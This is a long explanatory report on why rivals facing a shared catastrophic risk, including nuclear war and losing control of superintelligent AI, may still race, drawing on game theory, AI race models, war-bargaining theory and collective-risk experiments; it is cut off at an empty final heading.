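# Why a shared catastrophic risk may not bring rivals to cooperate: beliefs about unequal exposure

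## Why should a shared danger make rivals cooperate?

A shared catastrophic risk is a danger that could do grave harm to every side in a rivalry. Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are the usual examples, and many AI researchers now add the possibility that people lose control of very powerful AI systems. The rivals are mostly states and sometimes companies. Each can lower the danger through restraint, which means giving up some speed or advantage. Declining to do so is called racing.

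Since at least 1944, scientists and statesmen have argued that a shared catastrophic danger should make rivals cooperate, because no government wants to perish, whatever it thinks of the others. In practice, cooperation has been uneven. One possible reason is that the sides do not believe the danger threatens them equally. A government that expects to keep the danger under control, or to fare better than its rival in a disaster, has less to gain from restraint than the argument assumes. But cooperation also fails for other reasons, and telling the reasons apart requires two simple games and a few definitions.

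### The common-danger argument

In a memorandum of July 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt that any temporary advantage from the bomb might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He concluded that the need to head off so large a threat would give the wartime allies an unusual chance to settle their other differences. He later published parts of the memorandum in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

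After Hiroshima, the idea gained a slogan, *One World or None*, the title of a one-dollar paperback of essays published in 1946 by the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project. It sold 100,000 copies. *Time*, in its review *World War III Preview*, repeated the estimate that a single bomb above Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. In his essay, which Teaching Social Studies quotes in *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, Albert Einstein called for the "one world" of the title, "a supranational organization" strong enough to stop any country from waging war.

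*Revisiting One World or None* (2007), Ivan Oelrich's introduction to the book for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the scientists' case to two convictions. They believed that the bomb was no secret, since any technically advanced nation could repeat what the Americans had done, and that there was no defence against it, since one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city. Each conviction removes a reason for a country to feel safer than its neighbours, because no country can count on keeping the weapon to itself or on surviving a war fought with it. The essayists said much less about the rivalry, and Oelrich observes that none of them foresaw the division of the world into two hostile camps.

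The danger was obvious by 1955, when Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others addressed both Cold War camps in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. "All, equally, are in peril," they wrote, and if people understood the peril they might "collectively avert it". Yet they also expected any ban on hydrogen bombs to collapse once war broke out, because a side that made the bombs while its enemy did not "would inevitably be victorious". Everyone can be in equal peril while one side could still win by cheating, so a shared danger does not guarantee cooperation.

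Ronald Reagan made a version of this argument that left out cheating. At a dinner in Geneva on 19 November 1985, during his first summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, Reagan told the Soviet foreign minister that news of aliens coming to attack the Earth on Halley's Comet would unite all the peoples of the world. He repeated this in his toast, according to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), which the National Security Archive has published. Two weeks later, in his *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School* (1985), he said he had made the same point to Gorbachev in private, telling him to "just think how easy his task and mine might be" if a threat came from another planet. "I shall not dispute this hypothesis," Gorbachev told a Moscow audience in his *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee* (1987), though he thought it early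 to worry about an invasion.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the example strongly favors it. Neither superpower would have built the invaders, been able to aim them at the other, or gained by reaching them first. In contrast, the rivals themselves make nuclear weapons and advanced AI, partly for use against each other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two simple models for this situation. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared them in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis only ranked the outcomes from best to worst, so the numbers here are illustrative. A's result comes first and B's second.

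In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both held back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 5 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Promises do not help, because each side would gain by breaking its own. The gap between 5 and 0 is the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to come first than second when no disaster happens.

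Suppose the rivals also share a danger. If either side races, there is a one in ten chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 30. Each side then loses 3 on average, so both numbers fall by 3 in every box where at least one side races.

| Trust game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B restrains, A now does better to restrain as well (3 against 2). If B races, A still does better to race (−2 against −3), since A is in danger either way and would also be behind if it restrained. This is a trust game, in which each side wants to cooperate only if the other does. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but will lose it if one runs off after a rabbit.

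The danger removes the incentive to race alone only if the expected loss exceeds 2, because racing alone was originally worth 2 more than mutual restraint. With an expected loss of 1, racing alone is still worth 4, compared with 3 for mutual restraint, so the sides remain in a prisoner's dilemma, with worse results for both.

It also matters which outcomes the danger affects. Suppose the disaster comes only when both sides race, as when two armed states blunder into war. Then the payoff for mutual racing drops from 1 to −2, but the payoff for racing alone stays at 5. Jervis warns that this produces a different game, Chicken, in which each side wants to avoid the collision but wants the other to swerve. Threats and shows of recklessness then become useful. A worse disaster can therefore make rivals behave worse, unless it also removes the advantage of racing alone.

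Several recent writers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, removes the advantage of racing ahead of a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) both describe the race to build it as a trust game, because the winner might still lose control of it.

A trust game offers better prospects for cooperation than a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual racing is still a stable outcome in it. A hunter may chase the rabbit because he misunderstands the situation, doubts some third member of the party, or never considers that everyone might cooperate. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both did,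 and he favoured building. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

These tables leave out a lot, including the fact that governments deal with each other repeatedly. Jervis points out that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely comes to resemble a stag hunt, because a government that cheats can expect to be punished for it later. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, went further and argued that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem. This report uses them only to show exactly where a government's belief about its own safety enters the decision.

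### Exposure, and beliefs about it

A side's exposure is the loss it can expect from a danger, which is the chance of the disaster times the harm that side would suffer. The 3 in the second table is this exposure, a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 30. It is the same for A and B only by assumption.

Besides the chance of a catastrophe and the harm it would do, governments weigh what they would lose if a rival gained the advantage. People often count all three together as "the risk". Jervis recounts that in the American dispute over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that letting the Russians get there first made catastrophe "all but certain". They disagreed about how much the country would lose by coming second. That loss differs in kind from the other two considerations because it is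 the rival's gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China: being overtaken, setting off a war, and losing control of the technology. War and loss of control threaten both countries, but only one of them can be overtaken, and that danger is a reason to speed up.

Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that is 90% sure it can control a superintelligence, and so sees a 10% chance that building one would lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. It therefore builds, because 10% is less than 20%. This conclusion depends heavily on considering the two outcomes equally bad.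 If the government were certain that China could control its system, and thought Chinese dominance less than half as bad as the loss of humanity, waiting would be the better choice at the same percentages.

Two beliefs can make a side think its own exposure is low. *Control belief* is the belief that the disaster is less likely if one's own side handles the dangerous technology. *Survival belief* is the belief that one's own side would suffer less than others if the disaster came. A side can hold one without the other, and they produce different attitudes to the rival. A government with a strong control belief may be terrified of anyone else having the technology, while one with a strong survival belief can be fairly calm about the disaster whoever causes it.

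Reagan expressed the hope behind a survival belief in his speech at Fallston High School, a few paragraphs before the passage about aliens. He told the pupils that he would not negotiate away the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to develop a shield against ballistic missiles, and called it "an insurance policy for your future". Gorbachev granted Reagan's point about an alien invasion but replied that there was "no roof on earth or in space" to protect anyone from a nuclear storm, restating the scientists' premise of 1946 that no defence exists.

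Safety can sometimes make cooperation easier. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see, and can risk trusting others. But if it would also lose little from a general breakdown of cooperation, others have "few hostages for its good behavior". The prospects for cooperation are best when a broken agreement would not ruin a state but a collapse of all agreement would hurt it badly.

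Some differences in exposure are real. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could ignore small upheavals on the Continent that might have undone Austria, so its policy was more relaxed. But leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, as Jervis puts it, and this believed exposure may not match the facts. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a much greater threat than Britain did. It is hard to separate belief from actual exposure in this case, because France had a land border with Germany and Britain did not.

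A false belief affects a government's choice as much as a true one. In the formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), states shift from racing to restraint depending on the cost they perceive, whether or not that perception is accurate. The remedy, however, depends on whether the belief is true. Evidence might correct a mistaken belief that exposure is unequal, but if exposure really is unequal, evidence would only confirm it, and the more exposed side would have to offer the other something in exchange for restraint.

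### Other reasons why cooperation fails

When rivals fail to cooperate against a common danger, unequal exposure is one suspect among several.

A country can free-ride even if it believes that it is as exposed to a danger as everyone else, because it would prefer that others make the sacrifice. When many countries share a danger, each benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it restrains itself, and a small contributor may reasonably think that its own part will not decide the outcome. This explanation fits best when there are many parties, and less well when two large powers know that the outcome depends on them.

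Distrust prevents cooperation only in the trust game, where a side would restrain itself if it were sure the other would too. Bohr, looking back in 1950, blamed "the lack of mutual confidence" for the failure of the atomic talks at the United Nations, and Gorbachev complained in 1987 of "a shortage of trust". Good inspection ought to help a distrustful government. It ought to matter much less to one with a strong control belief, which would rather have the dangerous technology itself even if it could be sure its rival didn't. But a government's response to inspection is an imperfect test of its motive, because governments have a separate reason to refuse inspectors. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets.

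Domestic interests can make racing attractive to some people in a country even when it is bad for the country as a whole. Jervis mentions pressure from a military-industrial complex, which leads a state to value arms for their own sake. A sign of this would be a policy that changes with the fortunes of the contractors, ministries or firms that benefit from it but hardly responds to news about the danger.

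A government may also doubt the science. The signatories of the manifesto conceded that no expert would call the worst results of a nuclear war certain, only possible, and a government may sincerely think the chance of disaster too small to justify sacrifices to prevent it. This doubt resembles control belief, since both lead a government to expect no disaster from its own programme. But a government that doubts the science should think the technology fairly safe in anyone's hands, including its rival's. If it dismisses the danger at home and warns of it abroad, doubt is probably not the explanation.

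These causes can operate together, and a government's stated motives are weak evidence of which one matters most. A government that wants to race to benefit its contractors has a strong incentive to say that it can be trusted with the danger and its rival cannot.

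## How does confidence in one's own side change the choice?

A side that trusts its own handling of a dangerous technology will hold back only if the possible disaster is very bad. If it also expects its rival to race, a worse possible disaster can make it more eager to race, because it would rather take the risk itself than leave it to the rival. Both effects appear in the model by Roussel and colleagues when the two states can disagree about which of them is safer.

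### A race between two states

Each state in the model either races to build superintelligence or holds back. A state that holds back keeps building slowly, with full precautions, and may still finish first. There are three possible results. The state may win safely, which is worth 1 to it. Its rival may win safely, which leaves the first state with 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage (at W = 1 the winner takes everything). Or whichever state wins may lose control of its system, and both states then suffer a loss of C from the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, since human extinction would be a larger loss than supremacy is a gain.

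A state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and how fast it goes. Racing against a rival that holds back multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where e is about 2.718 and B measures the speed gained by cutting corners. If B is 1.5, even odds become about 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance of winning. If both race, neither gains on the other, so equal rivals each have a 50% chance.

Cutting corners also creates the danger. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance that a winner that raced loses control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance at all for a winner that held back. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the race ends when one state finishes. A state can therefore expect:

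> chance of winning × (1 − own risk − own risk × C) + chance of losing × ((1 − rival's risk) × (1 − W) − rival's risk × C)

The numbers here and in the discussion of control belief are this report's own calculations from that formula. This example has two equal rivals, a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1) and a speed gain of 1.5. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so holding back is better once C passes about 1.6. If the rival races, a state that holds back has an 18% chance of winning safely and an 82% chance of losing and bearing the risk from what the rival builds. Holding back is then worth 0.182 − 0.123C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.150C, so holding back is better only once C passes about 8.9.

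For equal rivals, the outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Below a severity of 1.6, both race (which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game (Trust). Above 8.9, each holds back whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

The remaining outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states moved at the same speed. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader holds back even though the follower races. The leader will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

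Restraint becomes easier when the prize is split more evenly. With W at 0.7, the figures for equal rivals fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence usually encourages restraint, because it makes cutting corners a less reliable way to win.

Roussel and colleagues think open letters, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes of 2023 and 2024 suggest that governments see the cost of losing control, C, as higher than they used to. They find this hopeful because a higher C moves states towards restraint in their model. But the model assumes both states see the danger the same way. They leave differing beliefs to future work, although their hopeful conclusion depends on whether states' beliefs differ.

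### What a control belief does to the numbers

The formula can include a control belief if a state estimates its own risk and its rival's separately. In the original model, a state that takes less risk also moves more slowly. Here the speed gain is fixed at 1.5, so a lower estimate of one's own risk represents better handling of the technology, not more caution. The rivals are again equal, and the winner takes everything.

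| Own risk if it races | Rival's risk if it races | C above which restraint is better, if the rival holds back | C above which restraint is better, if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 15% | 2.9 | 113 |
| 5% | 15% | 6.8 | never |
| 5% | 30% | 6.8 | never |

A state that puts its own risk at 5% instead of 15% has less to fear from racing, so a catastrophe must be about four times as bad (6.8 instead of 1.6) before it will hold back alongside a restrained rival. The effect is larger when the state expects its rival to race, as the last column shows. If it puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 15%, the required severity rises from 8.9 to 113. With a slightly larger difference, no catastrophe is bad enough to make it hold back.

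When its rival is racing, a state that thinks it is the safer of the two may race to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because holding back makes the rival more likely to win. If the state holds back, the rival wins 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.82 times the rival's risk. If both race, each wins half the time, and the chance is half the state's own risk plus half the rival's. When both risks are 15%, racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 12.3% to 15%. But if the state believes its own risk is 5% and the rival's is 30%, it expects racing to lower the chance from 24.5% to 17.5%.

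The two options are equally dangerous when a state's own risk is about 64% of its rival's. Below that ratio, a state believes that racing protects everyone. This protection is worth more when the catastrophe would be worse, so a graver warning strengthens the case for racing. A state doesn't need much arrogance to fall below the ratio. If a government thinks its rival has a 15% chance of losing control, it only has to put its own chance at 9.5%.

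If the rival holds back, a worse catastrophe still favours restraint, even for the confident state. When C is above 6.8, the state in the table's last row is in a trust game, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Suppose C is 10. A state that puts both risks at 15% holds back whatever it expects its rival to do, but one that puts them at 5% and 30% holds back only if it is at least 88% sure that its rival will too. Raising C further lowers that threshold, but never below 63%. If the confident state thinks its rival is less than 63% likely to hold back, every increase in C makes racing more attractive to it.

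Inspection can matter even to a state with a strong control belief, if it thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough. If it puts the severity below 6.8, it would race even against a rival it knew was holding back, so inspection would be useless.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result by another route. In Tan's model two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work that humans can, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize V. Deployment costs I and goes safely with probability π. If it goes wrong, both players lose D. The advantage of leading over following is then:

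> π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

If the players are equally safe, the last term is zero and the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". If a player believes it is safer than its rival, the last term is positive and grows with D. Tan calls this term the "saviour premium" and concludes that the players most worried about a catastrophe, and about their rival's carelessness, have the strongest incentive to deploy first.

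The cancellation is complete only because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy, so waiting cannot prevent anything. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that holds back keeps some chance of winning safely, so the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe still deters equally matched states.

Deterrence also works in a newer model, presented in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. At a middling level, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, and at a high level, racing forever is no longer stable. But the risk depends only on how far ahead of safety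 the leading firm is, so neither firm has any reason to think the technology is safer in its own hands. Mutual deterrence is more reliable when neither side has such a reason.

A survival belief works more simply, by lowering C, the loss that the state holding it expects from a catastrophe. A state that would lose 10 but expects to lose only 1.5 races whatever its rival does. As long as it thinks the two sides are equally likely to cause the disaster, a graver warning never pushes it towards racing, but the warning has less effect on its choice. A survival belief also weakens the protective motive that comes with a control belief.

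### How can both sides think themselves safer?

Two rival AI developers may each believe they are safer than the other, but at most one of them can be right, whatever the evidence that some developers are safer than others.

Scholars of war have long argued over a similar puzzle. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows how such disagreement can rule out a settlement. Suppose two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain $30 by fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. If both are certain they will win, each expects to gain $80. No split of $100 gives both that much, so they fight.

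Fearon then asks how two sensible governments could both expect to win. Nationalist feeling might mislead them, or the question might be so complicated that their analysts reach different answers from the same facts. He finds both explanations plausible, but neither is fully rational in the economist's strict sense, which requires people with the same information to reach the same estimate. The remaining explanation is that each government has private information about its own forces. But a rational government should realise this and distrust its own estimate, and both would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they also have incentives to misrepresent it, so neither can simply take the other's word.

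The same reasoning applies to safety. A developer has seen its own precautions at work and has only a vague idea of its rival's. It could ask, but any developer that wants others to stand aside has a reason to exaggerate how careful it is.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that a rival's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. They can then bet on who has the higher number, at a small cost to each, but only if both agree. If Alice rolls a 4, she might think her chances are good. But Bob will not bet on a 3 or lower, so if he agrees to bet he has at least a 4, and Alice cannot win. She should therefore bet only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 is no longer good enough for either of them. Once both will bet only with a 6, the best result is a tie, which isn't worth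 the cost, so neither bets whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay prove that rational states in this position never go to war out of mutual optimism, because each would learn from the other's confidence. The result still holds if states are careless in some ways, such as ignoring unwelcome news. It can fail if the two sides' starting assumptions differ enough and private information doesn't explain the difference.

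The proof assumes that either side can impose a settlement, even if the other would rather fight. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, consider this unrealistic and use a more standard model, in which one state makes a final offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. If it is confident that the opponent is weak, it offers little. A weak opponent accepts the offer, but a strong one refuses it and war follows. In this model, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic.

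Slantchev and Tarar's argument is the stronger one for a race, because a state that holds back cannot make its rival hold back too, whereas Alice can always refuse the bet. Fey and Ramsay later studied wars that either side can start alone, which are closer in structure to a race. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), they find that mutual optimism is never necessary for war in this setting. If one country would expect to do better by fighting in any circumstances, there is some risk of war. They even construct a case in which two pessimistic countries fight, because each reasons that its decision matters only if the other is not about to attack, and that a country that isn't about to attack is probably weak.

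A rival's eagerness to fight can be poor evidence of its strength. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, points out that a country may fight because it cares a great deal about the issue, even if it doubts that it will win. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that the Russians lacked confidence but were determined, while French and German decision-makers took their enemy's choice as a justification for their own offensive plans.

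It is hard to tell why a rival is racing to build dangerous AI. It may have good safety methods, badly want to win, think a catastrophe unlikely, or expect everyone else to race. Only good safety methods would give the other side a reason to think better of the rival's safety. So two developers can watch each other race for years while each stays confident that it is the safer one.

### Are people naturally overconfident?

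Slantchev and Tarar note that none of this learning occurs if a leader thinks his own superiority is obvious and his opponent is incapable of seeing it. He then takes the opponent's confidence as just more foolishness. Two well-known findings in psychology might explain such attitudes, but later tests have weakened both.

One form of overconfidence is unrealistic optimism. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On the whole, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. Chan and Feldman repeated one of Weinstein's later studies in 2020 and found a weaker version of the same tendency, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, according to FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in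 an online catalogue of replications.

Researchers disagree about what the answers mean. Suppose that 5 people in 100 carry almost all the risk of some disease. The other 95 are right to call their risk below average, so a survey of all 100 will look optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for statistical effects of this kind and found no remaining optimism.

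Driving is a closer parallel to handling a dangerous technology. In 1981 Ola Svenson found that most drivers considered themselves safer and more skilful than the median driver, though at most half of them can be. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* reports a successful replication with 1,203 participants. This may be partly because drivers define good driving differently, and each does well by their own definition. Rival AI developers could easily do the same, each judging safety by the precautions it is best at.

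But people tend to rate themselves above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones. Justin Kruger reported this pattern in 1999, and *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022) revisited it. Keeping control of a powerful new technology is presumably hard, so rivals may not overrate their ability to do it as drivers overrate their driving.

The other finding is the illusion of control, the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for expecting more personal success than the real odds justify. In one of her 1975 studies, people who had picked their own lottery ticket asked an average of $8.67 to sell it, compared with $1.96 for people who had been handed one. In another, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, some participants learned their ticket's three numbers one at a time over several days, and others learned them all at once. The experimenters then offered to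 swap the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned the numbers slowly, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

The evidence for the illusion of control has held up badly. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, cites four experiments from 1995 that cast doubt on the effect's robustness. In the largest test, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. They found that choosing rarely makes people feel more likely to get what they want, unless it actually does make this more likely. People may have another reason for holding on to a lottery ticket they picked, such as the regret they would feel if they gave it away and it won.

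A related experiment has held up somewhat better when repeated. Langer and Jane Roth had people predict the outcome of a purely random task, and those who happened to succeed early formed a higher opinion of their ability. FORRT's entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance* lists two replications from 2022, one successful with a smaller effect and one with mixed results. If the finding is sound, it is the most relevant of the group, because a developer or government that has had no serious accident so far may owe this partly to luck and may mistake that luck for ability.

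All of these experiments tested individuals, mostly students and online volunteers with little at stake. Governments have staffs whose job is to question optimistic estimates, though they also have officials who gain by agreeing with the leader. A general human bias is a weak explanation for the confidence of two rival governments, since private information and different safety standards could produce the same confidence without any bias.

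### Would it help if rivals knew more about each other?

Models of technology races give mixed answers on whether more openness would help if both sides are confident because each sees only its own work. Nearly all of these models deal with information about who is ahead rather than who is safe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known warning against openness. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and it causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for the team as a disaster.

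Suppose two teams are at full enmity, and their abilities may differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by abandoning every precaution. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's ability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. The danger comes from close races. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can take precautions and still stay ahead, but one that knows its rival is close drops them to keep its lead. When nobody knows who is ahead, dropping precautions gives every team the same modest gain in its chance of winning, which in this example isn't worth the risk of causing a disaster.

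Halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Adding teams usually raises it, and with five teams at full enmity it is 60% even if all of them are ignorant.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, so C, in the terms used by Roussel and colleagues, is always zero. That is far below the level at which equal rivals would hold back out of fear, so the model does not prove that fear cannot work.

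Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify the warning about openness. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, they model states that trade safety for performance in a race to build a dangerous military technology. They find that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart and harder when they learn that they are close, so openness may lower or raise the risk. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

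Fudenberg and Koh favor openness because mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a fixed period before deploying them. A firm that starts racing can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. They disagree with Armstrong and colleagues mainly because the two models treat timing differently. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety once, so learning about a rival can only tempt them to choose less of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, and each holds back partly because it knows that its rival would see it racing and race too.

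To correct a mistaken control belief, rivals would have to share evidence of how often their precautions fail. In the worked example, where the rival's risk is 15%, a state that puts its own risk at 9% finds racing against a racing rival more attractive as the catastrophe gets worse, while a state that puts it at 10% finds it less attractive. Estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence are far too imprecise to distinguish 9% from 10%, so a government could sincerely believe either one.

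## What do experiments with unequal risk show?

A government can only estimate its exposure to a catastrophe. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how likely each player is to suffer and how badly, so experiments can test whether safer players do less to prevent a shared disaster. Most of these experiments use versions of one game designed to model climate change. In some experiments, groups with unequal risk fail more often than groups with equal risk, and in others they do as well or better.

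### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the game in 2008. In each group, six students received €40 each and played ten rounds. In every round, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, half of the group's money, all six kept whatever they had left, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the students had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had kept, depending on the group, as *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts.

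Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

A student who pays an equal share puts in €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays, a student ends up with an average of €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So the groups at 10% did better by accepting the risk. The failures at 90% are harder to justify, because everyone in those groups would have gained from success and the groups missed the target only narrowly. At that level of risk the students are in a trust game, because no student can raise €120 alone and paying makes sense only if enough others pay.

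The same arithmetic applies when exposure is unequal. Students who care only about average winnings will pay no more than they expect to lose in the disaster, which is €40 times the risk. Suppose three students face a risk of 90% and the other three a risk of 30%. The exposed students would pay up to €36 each and the safer ones up to €12, for a total of €144, which is more than the €120 target. But an equal split of €20 each would fail, because the safer students expect to lose only €12. The group can therefore still reach the target as long as the average risk is above 50%, but some players must pay much more than others, and they have to settle who pays what.

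Students who wrongly believed that their risk was 30% would refuse an equal split too.

### Groups in which some players are safer

The most pessimistic result comes from Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013), who gave some players more money than others and varied who was at greater risk. *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019) reports that 87% of the groups in this experiment reached the target when everyone was equally rich, and 62% did when money was unequal but risk was not. When the rich players also had a lower risk than the poor ones, the success rate was considerably lower than in any other condition, including the one where the rich had the higher risk. Burton-Chellew and colleagues attribute this to the rich, who paid a smaller proportion of their money when they were less at risk.

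One would expect this if low exposure weakens cooperation. But Burton-Chellew and colleagues never made risk unequal among players with equal money, so their results can't show the effect of unequal risk alone.

Waichman and colleagues tested the effect of unequal losses alone, with 510 students in Kiel and Rostock. Each group had six members, €240 in total and a target of €120. A group that missed the target had a two in three chance of a disaster. In equal groups, the disaster took 75% of what each member had left. In unequal groups, it took 90% from three members and 60% from the other three, so the average loss was the same. Of the 21 equal groups, 8 reached the target (38%), compared with 14 of the 21 unequal groups (67%). If unequal losses made no difference, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence that they help is tentative, but there is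 no sign that they hurt.

The safer players contributed much more than self-interest predicts. If nobody had paid, a safer player would have kept €24 on average, while one who paid an equal share kept only €20. Yet in the successful groups, the safer players contributed 48% of the total. Waichman and colleagues suggest that once players expect to avoid the disaster, they stop thinking about how much each would have lost, and an equal split looks fair.

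They also suggest that inequality makes players more forgiving. In an equal group, anyone who pays less than the others is obviously shirking, and the rest may refuse to make up the difference. Someone who pays less in an unequal group might have an excuse. The results of the last round fit this explanation. Of the 13 equal groups that could still reach the target in that round, 5 failed, compared with 2 of 16 unequal groups.

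In a further condition, Waichman and colleagues also gave the safer players more money (€48 against €32), the combination with which groups had done so badly in Burton-Chellew and colleagues' experiment. Here 59% of groups succeeded, close to the 57% when only money was unequal. Self-interested players should never have succeeded in this condition. The rich, safe players paid about €24 each in successful groups, though they stood to lose only €19.20 on average.

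Reindl (2022) ran a similar comparison in Vienna with 168 people in groups of four. Each player had 40 tokens to contribute over ten rounds and another 40 that they could not contribute but could lose. The group needed to contribute 80 in total. If it failed, each player lost a fixed 30 tokens in equal groups, and 20 or 40 in groups with unequal losses. Eight of the 10 equal groups and 7 of the 11 groups with unequal losses reached the target. So did 8 of the 11 groups in which only money was unequal, and all 10 in which the poorer players also had more to lose.

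Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2025), in *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, interpret Reindl's results as showing that unequal vulnerability had no effect on success, which seems right for groups with equal money. The perfect score in the last condition is more surprising, but it is only two groups better than the equal condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reindl attributes it to the richer players feeling responsible for the poorer ones, who were also more vulnerable.

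### Bargaining with a safer partner

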